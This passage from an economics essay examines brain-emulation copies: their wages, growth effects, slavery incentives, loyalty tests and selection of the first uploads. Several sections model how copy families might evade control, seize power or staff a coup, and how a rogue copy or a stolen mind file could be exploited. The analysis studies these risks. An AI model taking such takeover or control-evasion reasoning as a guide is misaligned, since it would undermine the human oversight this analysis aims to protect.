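Suppose an hour of a copy's legal work brings in w dollars, and the hardware and energy for that hour cost c. While w is above c, whoever starts another copy makes money. That might be an employer or an investor. It might also be the lawyer herself, whose new copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. But each extra lawyer makes the next one less valuable, so w falls. Copying stops being profitable when

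w = c

High pay attracts biological workers too, but raising and training a lawyer takes decades. Factories could make the hardware for copies as fast as they make other machines.

In the production function Hanson uses, hourly pay is proportional to L^(−0.75) if only the amount of labour, L, changes. For pay to fall from ten times the cost of running an emulation to just that cost, the number of workers would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 22. A biological workforce would take generations to grow that much.

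Hanson gave a fuller version of the rule in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. In symbols, it is roughly

w = c + T/(N × h) + e

T is the cost of training a copy for the job, N is the number of trained copies made from it, and h is the hours each one works. A training cost of $1 million, spread over a million copies that each work 1,000 hours, adds a tenth of a cent to the hourly wage. The last term, e, is the extra pay needed to get at least two able copies to compete for the job.

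If only one person's copies can do a job, they can charge well above cost, as a software company can for a product nobody else sells. Hanson expects this advantage to disappear for almost all jobs once about 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Pay would then be at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. These thresholds are his judgment and don't follow from the formula.

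Copies might also refuse to work for so little. In 1994 Hanson considered a lawyer who agrees to be copied only if the copy would find its life worth living. Pay then stops falling at the lowest wage that any capable lawyer will accept for her copies. Most lawyers could refuse without changing the result, because copies of the few who agreed could fill every vacancy. The wage argument is therefore hard to avoid as long as copying is legal and copies are cheap, since it requires only a handful of skilled people who would rather have many poor copies than none.

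Biological lawyers would have to compete at the same price. In some models, though, human workers do better. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues that human wages need not fall even if machines can produce everything. The post defines full automation by what the machines' inputs cost now, and heavy use could make some of those inputs, such as electricity, much more expensive. In Hanson's own growth model, wages for service by a real human can rise with the economy if customers will pay for it, perhaps as a mark of status.

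### Why growth speeds up

The model is in Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It starts from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, and Hanson sets them at α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. His one change to the usual version is to define labour as the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them.

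When inputs multiply together like this, the growth rate of output is a weighted sum of their growth rates. Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Investors add to ordinary capital until its return equals the interest rate, which makes K grow at the rate g. Computers keep getting cheaper, so investors add those faster, at g + p. While people do all the work, labour grows only at n:

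g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p)

Once factories can produce workers in the same way as computers, labour also grows at g + p:

g = a + βg + (α + γ)(g + p)

Hanson sets a at 1 percent a year and n at 1.5 percent, and assumes the price of computers halves every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. The first equation then gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, and the second gives 45 percent. The wage, like the price of computers, halves every two years.

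The table adds one case that Hanson does not calculate, in which computers stop getting cheaper.

| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can replace workers | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines can replace most workers, but jobs with an exponent of 0.05 stay human | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can replace workers, but computer prices stay constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

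In this model, the tenfold increase comes almost entirely from applying the falling price of computers to labour, which contributes far more to output than computers do today. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, growth would return to its old rate. Hanson regards the figures as conservative because the model's exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. If the model also includes technology that improves with experience, growth can keep accelerating.

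None of these cases gives a doubling every few weeks. *The Age of Em* bases that estimate on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how much growth sped up between the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Three eras are very few data points for fitting a trend. An earlier projection of the same kind, which Hanson cites in the growth paper, gave about 2025 as the median date for a change to doubling every one or two years. He warned that it was very uncertain, and no such change has happened.

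The production function may also overstate how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* analyses models in which growth is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve, even when machines do nearly everything else. A million extra engineers can't build a power station without a site, a permit and copper. In the exchange that Hanson records in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, the economist Bryan Caplan similarly expects regulation and scarce resources to limit growth, and would be amazed if copies even doubled the world's growth rate.

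*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts many such models into a common framework and concludes that AI might raise growth, reduce labour's share of income, or both. Hanson's result about wages seems safer than his result about growth, because it depends only on competition and cheap copies, while rapid growth also requires supplies of energy, materials and land to keep up.

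### Living on assets

In Hanson's model, biological people can get richer while their wages collapse if they keep a fixed fraction of the world's capital, which requires reinvesting part of their returns. A household that spent everything it earned would keep its savings but own a smaller share of the economy each year.

Many people have no savings to speak of, and Hanson told io9 that those without assets "may or may not get charity". In 1994 he advised people to diversify early and to find ways of selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares or property. Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a later post on his blog, has a more developed plan:

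1. A fund buys a broad mix of shares, bonds and property.
2. It splits each holding into two tickets. One becomes the asset if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date, and the other becomes the asset if they don't.
3. Workers buy the first kind of ticket, and investors who think the danger is remote buy the second.

The event must be easy to verify. Hanson suggests a fall in labour force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That seems too low, because it covers only one year of lost wages. Replacing 20 years of wages would cost up to $6,000 a year, depending on how fast the invested payout could grow. A small payout could replace many years of wages if it grew by 45 percent a year, but not if it grew by 4 percent. The plan also works only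 if a society in which most people have lost their jobs still honours the tickets.

### What a copy would cost at November 2026 prices

Hanson's scenario begins when a copy costs no more than the person it replaces. The following calculation illustrates how far away that is. It assumes that somebody already knows how to make a working copy, so it is not a forecast.

One copy running at human speed would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. According to Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price of an H100 in early November was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 if reserved in advance. At the reserved price, 20,000 chips cost

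20,000 × $3.26 = $65,200 an hour

A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so the copy would have to become 326 times cheaper. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. If the cost of a copy fell at the same pace, the time needed would be

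ln(326) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 14.5 years

| Chips per copy | Cost per hour | Multiple of $200 | Years at 36% a year | Years at 49% | Years at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $32,600 | 163 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| 20,000 | $65,200 | 326 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| 40,000 | $130,400 | 652 | 21 | 16 | 13 |

In these figures, the employer pays only for working hours. A copy that also rested for 16 hours a day would cost three times as much per hour of work, adding almost three years at the middle rate. At $200 an hour, copies would only just be competitive, and getting the cost down to $2 would take another eleven or twelve years.

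The level of biological detail matters more than any of this. Hanson's 1994 example assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 bits of fast memory. About 1,600 H100s would hold that much, at a cost of around $5,000 an hour. That is 25 times the professional's pay, a gap that would close in about eight years.

The rate of decline could also be wrong. Epoch AI measures arithmetic per dollar, but a copy needs so many chips mainly for their memory, which may not get cheaper as fast. Rents also fall unevenly. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the rental price of an H100 dropping from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely moving until March 2026.

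### Whether owning copies would pay

Supply and demand can predict the price of a copy's work, but not whether the copy or an owner receives the money. Hanson thinks slavery would be rare for a commercial reason. If free copies work for little more than their running cost, an owner gains almost nothing by refusing to pay them. An owner's profit per hour is

profit = w − c − s

where s is the cost of guarding the copy and keeping it hidden. When w equals c, the owner loses s.

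Hanson, however, does not expect the wage w to equal the running cost c. If a copy costs $10 an hour to run and the going wage is $40, an owner could make $30 an hour before paying for security. Part of the gap between wage and running cost covers training, which someone who steals a trained copy gets free. Even a margin of a dollar an hour on each of a million copies would bring in a million dollars an hour. Hanson had already warned in 1994 that a person who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies.

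Hanson also replies that slavery and docility are not especially productive. But in the same example, a slave who did half as much work as a free copy would still bring in $20 an hour for $10 of hardware. An owner could also restore a copy to the hour before it began to resist, which no past slaveholder could do. Caplan (2016) expects most copies to be slaves in effect, because neither the public nor the law would see them as human.

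Hanson's reading of history is also open to question. In the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, he writes that most slaves were captured in war, and that slave populations usually shrank unless wars replenished them, probably because raising children took too long to pay off. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), a blog post replying to him, calls his review of the history too quick and some of its statements wrong. Even if Hanson is right about the history, a slaveholder who could copy workers would have an advantage over earlier ones, because he could get another adult worker without a war or the wait for a child to grow up.

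Low wages would not discourage owners who want copies for reasons other than saving on labor, and cheap hardware would make it easier for them to afford copies. A rival could torture a stolen copy until it revealed the original's secrets, and Hanson notes that a credible threat to do so would give the rival power over the original. A firm might prefer an owned copy because it could delete the copy after showing it confidential files. Other owners might want someone to hurt.

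### Minimum wages, taxes and limits on copying

A government that disliked subsistence pay could set a minimum wage or cap the number of copies. Either would keep w above c, and Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias that this gap would tempt people to keep slaves. In his example, a copy costs $10 a year to create but the market wage is $100, so anyone who runs a hidden copy instead of hiring a legal one saves up to $90. He compares this to serfdom in Russia. He thinks catching offenders might require continual inspection of everything that could hold a computer, and he would prefer to let wages fall.

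In 1994 Hanson recommended taxing copies rather than banning them, and paying the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. But if a copy would otherwise work for $10, a $90 tax creates the same incentive to hide it as a $100 minimum wage. The main difference is that a minimum wage gives the money to copies that have jobs, while a tax gives it to the state, which passes it on to biological people who may be much richer than the copies. Hanson acknowledged in a footnote that, counted per copy, his proposal would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

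The incentive to break a rule depends more on how far it raises the cost of a copy's work above the cost of running the copy than on the kind of rule, so a modest tax leaves little to gain by cheating. Enforcement would be easiest at the start, because a copy that needs 20,000 chips fills a large part of a data centre and is hard to hide. As hardware improves, copies get easier to hide, and if the legal wage stays fixed while running costs fall, hiding them also gets more profitable.

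Governments would also face competition. Hanson expects businesses to avoid places with high minimum wages, and copies to flourish in the few countries that welcome them, which "would soon dominate the world". How soon depends on how fast those countries grow. If a country with 1 percent of world output allowed copying and grew at 45 percent a year, as in Hanson's formal model, while all other countries forbade copying and kept growing at 4.3 percent, its economy would match the rest of the world's in about 11 years. If its economy doubled every month, it would catch up in less than seven months. If copying only doubled its growth rate, which is more than Caplan expects, catching up would take over a century.

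Governments could negotiate a treaty or impose a trade embargo in eleven years, but probably not in seven months. The claim that regulation can't survive competition therefore depends on the least certain part of Hanson's scenario.

He also argues against delay on the grounds that hardware would keep improving during a ban. When the ban ended, the first few people scanned could run faster and multiply sooner, and might fill most jobs before anyone else had a chance. Starting early, while copies are slow and expensive, would give latecomers more time. This is a fair point against a temporary ban on copying, but not against a permanent tax or a cap on how many copies one person may have.

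### If AI does the same work for less

The assumption that now looks weakest is that AI would still be less than halfway to human ability when copies arrive. Most forecasts now have general AI arriving first. Hanson told io9 that veteran researchers typically reported moving 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years, which implied a wait of two to four centuries. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives his view as at least a century. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em*, a 2016 review of the book, had already described one assumption as especially uncertain, namely that intelligence is too hard to understand for AI to come first.

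Hanson was still using the book's title in 2026, when he gave a talk in Puerto Rico called *The Age of EM*. But in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI more broadly to be the most likely cause of the next jump in growth, "Perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms."

His equations allow for either, since the machine workers in the production function can be any machines that replace people. *AGI Scenarios* reaches a similar result without mentioning copies of people. In its model, wages stay high until automation passes a threshold. After that, an extra worker is worth no more than the capital that could replace them, and wages fall sharply. Caplan disputes much of the book, but he reports in Econlib that he and Hanson agree that cheap machines that are near-perfect substitutes for workers would drive wages down to subsistence, whatever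 kind of machines they were.

If an AI system does an hour's work for *a* dollars and a copy costs *c* dollars an hour to run, pay falls to *a*. When *a* is lower than *c*, a copy cannot earn enough to keep itself running. Copies would then be like biological people in Hanson's scenario, outcompeted at work and dependent on assets or somebody's generosity.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that a would be far below c. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while a copy would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. Better engineering would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of what it computes is irrelevant to office work. A faithful copy has to reproduce all of that computation, while AI developers can leave out whatever they don't need.

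The gap also seems to be growing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of using AI to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics falls five- to tenfold a year. If copies became cheaper only as fast as chips improve, AI's price would fall relative to theirs by a factor of three to seven every year. Test scores measure useful work imperfectly, and the trend may slow, but it would have to reverse for copies to catch up.

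Copies might still find work where customers want a particular person. A novelist's readers may want her next book from a mind that remembers writing the last one, and a family firm may want its founder's advice. The law could also create jobs for copies by requiring human judgment, for example from a juror, and accepting a copy as human. Other copies could still do something useful under the principle of comparative advantage, which says that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain from trade. But the principle doesn't imply that their pay will cover the cost of their hardware.

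Cheap AI would also remove most of the profit from owning copies of people, since nobody would need to steal a copy of a lawyer to do work that software does for less. Some people would still steal copies to learn their secrets or to abuse them.

Upkeep would be the main problem for the copies themselves. A biological person who loses a job to AI needs only food, housing and medical care, while running a copy continuously for a year costs about $571 million at $65,200 an hour. A fund of roughly $1.3 billion could pay for a copy indefinitely if the fund earned 5 percent a year and running costs kept falling at Epoch AI's rate.

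## Models of which minds are copied and how copies cooperate

A mind will be copied in large numbers only if the original person agrees to be scanned and someone wants to run the copies. Most people would fail to meet one of these conditions. Models of this selection mostly assume that copies are cheap. If AI does ordinary office work for less than copies would, the models apply better to jobs that people hesitate to give to anything but a trusted human mind, such as guarding secrets or commanding soldiers.

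### A few originals and very many copies

The best contract lawyer in a city has only so many hours, so she leaves work for the second best. A firm that could copy her would never need the second best. Once pay has fallen close to the cost of hardware, an emulated lawyer who is even 5 percent less productive than the best can't cover her running costs.

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore expects most copies to descend from the thousand people best suited to the work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his estimate as a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand. A thousand originals would be about one in eight million people alive today. If there were a trillion copies, each original would have a billion on average. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a "clan".

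The figure of a thousand is Hanson's judgment of how much variety an economy needs, and he does not derive it from a model. He gives reasons why the number might stay small. People would know the most common families by a single name, such as "John", and he expects those families to discriminate against rarer ones. He also thinks the first scans will be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans will be of young people who can still learn easily.

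Selection would also happen without employers. People who dread life as a copy would refuse the scan, and copies who dislike their lives would make few copies of themselves. In 1994 Hanson argued that cheap copying would let evolution act on human values again, so that most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. A survey of copies in such a world might find nearly all of them glad to exist, but it would leave out everyone who had refused to be scanned.

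### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan thinks employers would choose a different thousand people to copy than Hanson expects. In a review for Econlib, he asks why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Biological people would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Caplan adds that an employer could learn exactly how hard a mind can work by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel. The employer could then threaten every later copy with pain if it fell short.

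Hanson replied in several Overcoming Bias posts. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argues that threats of pain help only with routine physical labour, and that the best guide to what copies would be like is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody tortures into working. He and Caplan agree that competition would favour the most productive minds. But in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that none of the dozens of studies he used on worker productivity found robot-like workers to be the most productive. Personality research groups docility with passivity, which is linked to agreeableness but more strongly to neuroticism, and Hanson notes that neurotic people tend to be less productive.

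Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution. It shows that terror and creative work can coexist, but not that terror improved the work. Hanson has another answer for the first copies. He points out on Overcoming Bias that the first scans destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

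The two economists also tried to measure their disagreement. Caplan checked claims from five random pages of the book's middle sections and judged 80 percent of them wrong. Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63 percent, and traced half of the disagreements to the assumption that copies would be robot-like.

Hanson's evidence doesn't refute a weaker version of Caplan's objection. If one person in a million can do a job at the required level, there are 8,000 candidates worldwide. If docility and ability were unrelated, an employer could keep only the most docile tenth and still have 800 people, about as many as Hanson thinks the whole economy would need. If docile people are somewhat less able, the number falls, but probably not to zero. Employers who could get obedience without losing much ability would presumably select for both. The copies would then be driven, agreeable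 professionals who rarely say no but have friends and opinions of their own. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper about AI, supports this by comparing planned selection to domestication, since breeders don't produce selfish animals just because the livestock market is fiercely competitive. The comparison no longer applies once copies decide for themselves how many more copies to make.

Caplan thinks docility would also keep biological people safe. He argues that copies with ordinary human personalities would live through so many generations in one calendar year that even a 0.5 percent chance per generation of seizing everything would add up to about 40 percent a year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, or 3,000 years of experience if a generation lasts 30 years. With the same generation length and risk per generation, the yearly chance would be about 15 percent at 1,000 times human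 speed, which Hanson considers typical, and less than 0.02 percent at human speed. The danger in this argument therefore comes almost entirely from the copies' speed.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Employers might value a different trait even more than obedience. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what would happen if some copies were willing to be deleted for the sake of their copy family. He calls such a family a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony, and describes how it could outperform copies who each want to go on living:

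1. An operator saves a copy's state regularly and finds the moment at which it worked best.
2. When a short task comes in, the operator starts a copy from that moment and deletes it when the task is done.
3. If the job needs preparation, a copy first learns the background. The operator then saves a new state and starts short-lived copies from that.
4. The operator trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeps the best as the template for the next generation, and deletes the rest.
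5. The operator also tests copies of one saved state for loyalty, by staging temptations and by inspecting the software that runs them.
6. Each copy of the tested state works only briefly, and a fresh copy replaces it before experience can change its values.

Many of the gains depend on deleting copies freely, and a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted. Shulman estimates that the method could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. In a market where most workers barely earn enough to pay for their hardware, a much smaller advantage would let one family outbid the others for computers.

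### The arithmetic of rest

The simplest gain comes from skipping rest. A copy that works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses 24 hours of computing a day. If an operator instead starts a copy from the same rested state each morning and ends it each evening, the same work uses eight hours of computing.

The new copy remembers nothing of the day before, so it may have to spend part of the morning reading notes. If catching up takes b hours, each hour of useful work costs

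8 ÷ (8 − b) hours of computing

| Arrangement | Computing hours a day | Useful hours | Computing per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 8 hours, rests 16 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Works 12 hours, rests 12 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Restored each morning, nothing to catch up on | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Restored each morning, 2 hours of catching up | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Restored each morning, 5 hours 20 minutes of catching up | 8 | 2.67 | 3 |

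The first three rows are consistent with Hanson's claim that short-lived copies save a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Restoring a saved copy is cheaper than resting a worker who works eight hours a day, unless the new copy spends about two thirds of its day catching up. A lawyer who reviews unrelated contracts would need almost no time to catch up, but one in the third month of a complicated trial might need most of the day.

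A family could avoid part of the problem by letting one member live normally, with rest, and starting the others from that member's rested state each morning. With 1,000 day workers, the learner adds only 0.3 percent to the computing bill. Each worker would benefit from everything the learner had learned, but not from what the other 999 workers had learned the day before.

### How restoring limits drift

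Restoring also makes copies more predictable. Suppose one in 1,000 copies turns against the family during a year of running. In a force of a million copies that ran all year without being restored, about 1,000 would have turned by the end. If the operator replaced every copy with a fresh one after eight hours, about one in the whole force would have turned by the end of a shift. Each member could then trust the others without contracts or courts, because it would know their loyalties almost as well as its own.

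This calculation assumes that copies change sides independently, which is doubtful for copies of one mind. A million copies of the same state have the same blind spots, and an argument that wins over one will probably win over many. If the original had learned to hide a grudge well enough to pass the tests, every copy would have the grudge. Restoring the copies prevents slow change but doesn't remove a fault already in the saved file.

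Finding people who would accept such a life may not be hard, since a family of copies needs only one original. People disagree about whether deleting a copy kills anyone, and those who think it doesn't may see little to fear. According to the *Introduction*, copies facing the end of a short task would ask themselves "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether to die. Shulman adds that a soldier willing to die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

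He also has an argument for people who care only about themselves. Suppose A is about to be copied into B and C and cares equally about both, since both will be her future selves. If B could give up one unit of something to give C three, A would want B to do it, because her future selves would gain two units overall. A selfish B would refuse. So before the copying, A has reason to train herself to care about her copies as much as about herself.

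### Hanson's doubts about shared values

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that loyalty, both in nature and in human organisations, is strong in small groups and weaker in large ones. A team, for example, shares its aims more fully than a nation does. If sharing values were as easy and useful as Shulman suggests, Hanson would expect to see more of it on large scales.

Hanson also doubts that coordination depends mainly on shared values. People who want the same thing can still fail to organise, and strangers with different aims cooperate every day through property, contracts and trade. Copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before being created, including that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for hardware. A copy family would need enforceable property rights anyway to protect itself from other families, and applying them inside the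 family would take little extra effort.

Hanson's strongest point is that copies who do different jobs for years become good at different things, and nobody knows how to merge them into one mind with all their skills. A family of copies that keeps returning to a single state therefore loses much of this specialisation. He accepts that copies trained for the same job would trust one another more easily, but he sees no reason for that trust to spread across a whole economy.

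Shulman's claim is strongest for short, repetitive or secret work, where forgetting does little harm and loyalty matters a lot. It is weaker for work that depends on long experience with particular clients or machines.

### The same past and different futures

A shared past does not by itself make copies want the same outcome. If copies A and B both want a cure for malaria, either will give the other the laboratory if that brings the cure sooner. If both want to survive, their desires are similar, but A wants A to live and B wants B to live. A comment on Overcoming Bias argues that a family whose members all believe the individual comes first gains nothing from sharing that belief.

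A simple rule, similar to one that biologists use for relatives, shows how much depends on this. Let k be the weight a copy gives to another copy's interests compared with its own. It will accept a cost c so that the other can gain b if

k × b > c

When k is 1, a copy accepts any sacrifice that benefits the family overall, as in Shulman's model. When k is 0.2, the other copies must gain more than five times what it loses. A copy with 30 good years ahead of it would then accept deletion only if the others gained more than 150 good years. Running a replacement for the same 30 years would be far too little.

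Money is the easiest thing for copies to share. If Marta wakes up as two copies, they can split her savings and her $40,000 debt, but each may want Tom to herself. Survival is the hardest thing to share when there is only enough hardware for one copy. The two might agree on nearly everything else and still fight over that hardware, and each would be able to guess the other's plans.

Before the scan, Marta has no reason to favour either copy, so she might agree that a coin toss will decide which one stays with Tom or keeps the machine. This is fair to both, but the copy who loses the toss has a reason to break the agreement that Marta did not have when she made it. Something would have to enforce it, perhaps a court or a program that automatically shuts down the losing copy.

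Similarity does more to help copies cooperate when both are in the same position. If two copies separated only minutes ago and each must choose whether to keep a promise, they will probably make the same choice. Each may then prefer to keep the promise rather than have both break it. This effect fades as their lives diverge, and it disappears once one of them holds the only machine.

Even Hanson expects tension within families. In his scenario, copy families discourage members from competing or arguing with each other, and usually allow only one member into each social setting. Individual copies get their identity mainly from their jobs and teams. Cooperation therefore looks most reliable when copies share a project, have plenty of hardware and rarely want the same person or position.

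### Bostrom on competition without enjoyment

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Nick Bostrom, 2004) describes two possible results of uncontrolled competition among uploads. In the first, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that other firms design. A mind might buy a module for arithmetic first, then language, then planning, until only an efficient network of modules remains, and nothing in it is conscious. In the second, uploads may still be conscious, but they spend their lives on intense, repetitive work because those who stop to play fall behind.

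Competition could eliminate art, humour and play even if nobody disliked them, because a mind that spends an hour on them has an hour less to earn the price of another copy. These activities may have helped our ancestors by showing off their intelligence or health. Bostrom suggests that future minds could prove their abilities with less effort, for instance through direct inspection, and would then have no competitive reason to keep making art, joking or playing.

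Bostrom proposes that governments change what competition rewards by taxing the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidising those that live in ways worth caring about. If only one country did this, competitors elsewhere would outgrow it, so he concludes that the policy would need a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, and it would have to exist before the minds that benefit from unrestrained competition became strong enough to prevent it.

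Selecting among existing people could not produce either scenario, because even workaholics have human minds that enjoy some things. To get minds that enjoy nothing, engineers would have to remove parts of a brain and keep the rest working. Hanson doubts they could do this soon, because brains are so complex, and thinks weaker interest in art, sex or parenting is more likely than the complete loss of a major human capacity. He also argues that productive people tend to be happier. These points are somewhat reassuring about the early stages, but not about what could happen once engineers understand brains well enough to remove such parts.

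Shulman argues that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build, which reduces the danger of endless competition but increases the danger that one group will impose bad values on everyone. For rival states that want a treaty, he proposes inspection teams of trusted copies from each side. Open software would protect the team from tampering, the team's messages would be short and public, and the operators would regularly restore its members to earlier saved states so that they could not carry home military secrets. Hanson describes a smaller version, in which two copies study secret evidence inside a sealed computer that can send out only a single yes or no.

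### A government staffed by one person

A leader who wants to seize power today needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that none of them refuses is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 percent

If all 100 officers are copies of one person in the same state, and they all make the same decision, the chance is 95 percent. The real figure would be somewhere in between, because copies can hear different orders and react differently, but a ruler who had tested the original thoroughly could raise it.

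Shulman imagines an army, bureaucracy and police force staffed by billions of such copies, with perhaps one to watch every other resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. They might also be more willing to fight. In his example, a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who value their own lives would regard these losses as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat them as a larger version of its daily deletions, provided enough hardware survived to replace its members.

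That prospect depends on cheap hardware. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only a few thousand copies, far too few for an army. But even a hundred copies of one trusted aide could help a ruler greatly if they held the posts that control weapons, communications and the palace guard. One precaution is to fill such posts with copies of several unrelated people. If a crime needed the consent of copies of five people, and each person's copies had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing as a group, the chance of at least one refusal would be 23 percent, compared with 5 percent if all the copies came from one person.

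### Stolen minds and the case for starting early

A family of copies that depends on one tested state has a weakness that an ordinary organisation does not. Anyone who steals the file containing that state can run it privately, try thousands of threats and arguments on it, and then use the most effective one on the copies that guard secrets. Those copies would be meeting it for the first time, and they could not learn from earlier attempts because the operator routinely restores them to the tested state.

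Hanson expects copies to fear theft intensely and to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality. A copy in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and stay loyal. Even a stolen copy might keep its secrets for a while, because it could not be sure its captors were real.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link all the political risk of emulation to computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can generally keep control of their processors. If attackers can easily steal computing time, a small group could run many copies of themselves on other people's machines, making emulation more likely to upset the balance between states. They tentatively favour publishing the methods and software, which they think would make emulation safer if computers can be secured but possibly more dangerous if they can't.

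They also conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the same spending will buy about 400 times as much after 15 years. A breakthrough that would have produced 1,000 copies at first could then produce 400,000, giving whoever controlled the first good scan a much larger lead. The case for hurrying is somewhat weaker than it was in 2014, because AI companies have already built much of the computing capacity that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped emulation would precede.

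Scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer. More people would then already be scanned and ready to run when the technology worked, which should make it harder for one family to dominate. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Hanson is more worried about this order of events. He expects a broad change that people can see coming if computers are the last missing part, but a surprise that benefits only a few if models of brain cells come last. The second case seems quite possible, since the rules by which neurons change are now among the least understood parts of the problem.

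### Whom to upload first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to upload with selecting astronauts and Human Genome Project donors. They want informed volunteers aged 21 to 65 from many countries. They would prefer to upload several people at once, so that the donors would know others in the same situation and more people would see someone like themselves among the copies. They also say candidates should be compassionate, content with their lives and not strongly motivated by power.

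Feygin and colleagues would select people to upload in three stages: a widely advertised application, a long set of personality tests, and a period in which the finalists live with one another and the research team. They would exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also exclude members of the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. If safety were the main purpose, they would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, so that one rogue copy could not act unopposed.

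Feygin and colleagues are too confident in considering it inevitable that an emulation will become superintelligent, since a copy on today's hardware would think at roughly human speed and cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They also suggest copying somebody passive who dislikes conflict. Such a person might be less likely to seize power, but would also be easier for an owner to exploit or a thief to intimidate. A record of refusing improper orders would be a better qualification for a post that controls weapons.

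Shulman also recommends selecting and testing early copies for benevolence, since the families of copies made from them might shape the future. No personality test has yet measured how someone behaves among many copies of themselves. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, presents emulation as an unstable stage that might help people build safe AI. On that view, the first people copied should be people who can do this work and would hand over power afterwards.

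Feygin and colleagues plan to support the donor for life after the scan, but the scanning methods now foreseeable would kill the donor. Few ethics committees would let a healthy person volunteer on those terms. The first people scanned are more likely to be those who were already dying and had paid a company to preserve their brains. A selection panel could not interview these donors, but it could still decide which of them to scan first.

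## What existing law would say about a digital copy

No court has ruled on a digital copy of a person. A lawyer advising a copy would have to work from laws written for corpses, data, software and animals. Suppose a company could scan a whole human brain, which nobody can do yet. Ruth, a 68-year-old accountant from Ohio with terminal cancer, travels to Oregon in 2026, where the company preserves and scans her brain in a process that destroys it. Years later a second company buys the scan file and runs a copy, which wakes up believing it is Ruth.

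### When Ruth dies

Whether the first company's staff commit a crime depends on whether Ruth is dead when they start. Most US states define death much as the Maine Revised Statutes' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1983) does. A person is dead after the "irreversible cessation" either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain, and doctors must judge this by accepted medical standards.

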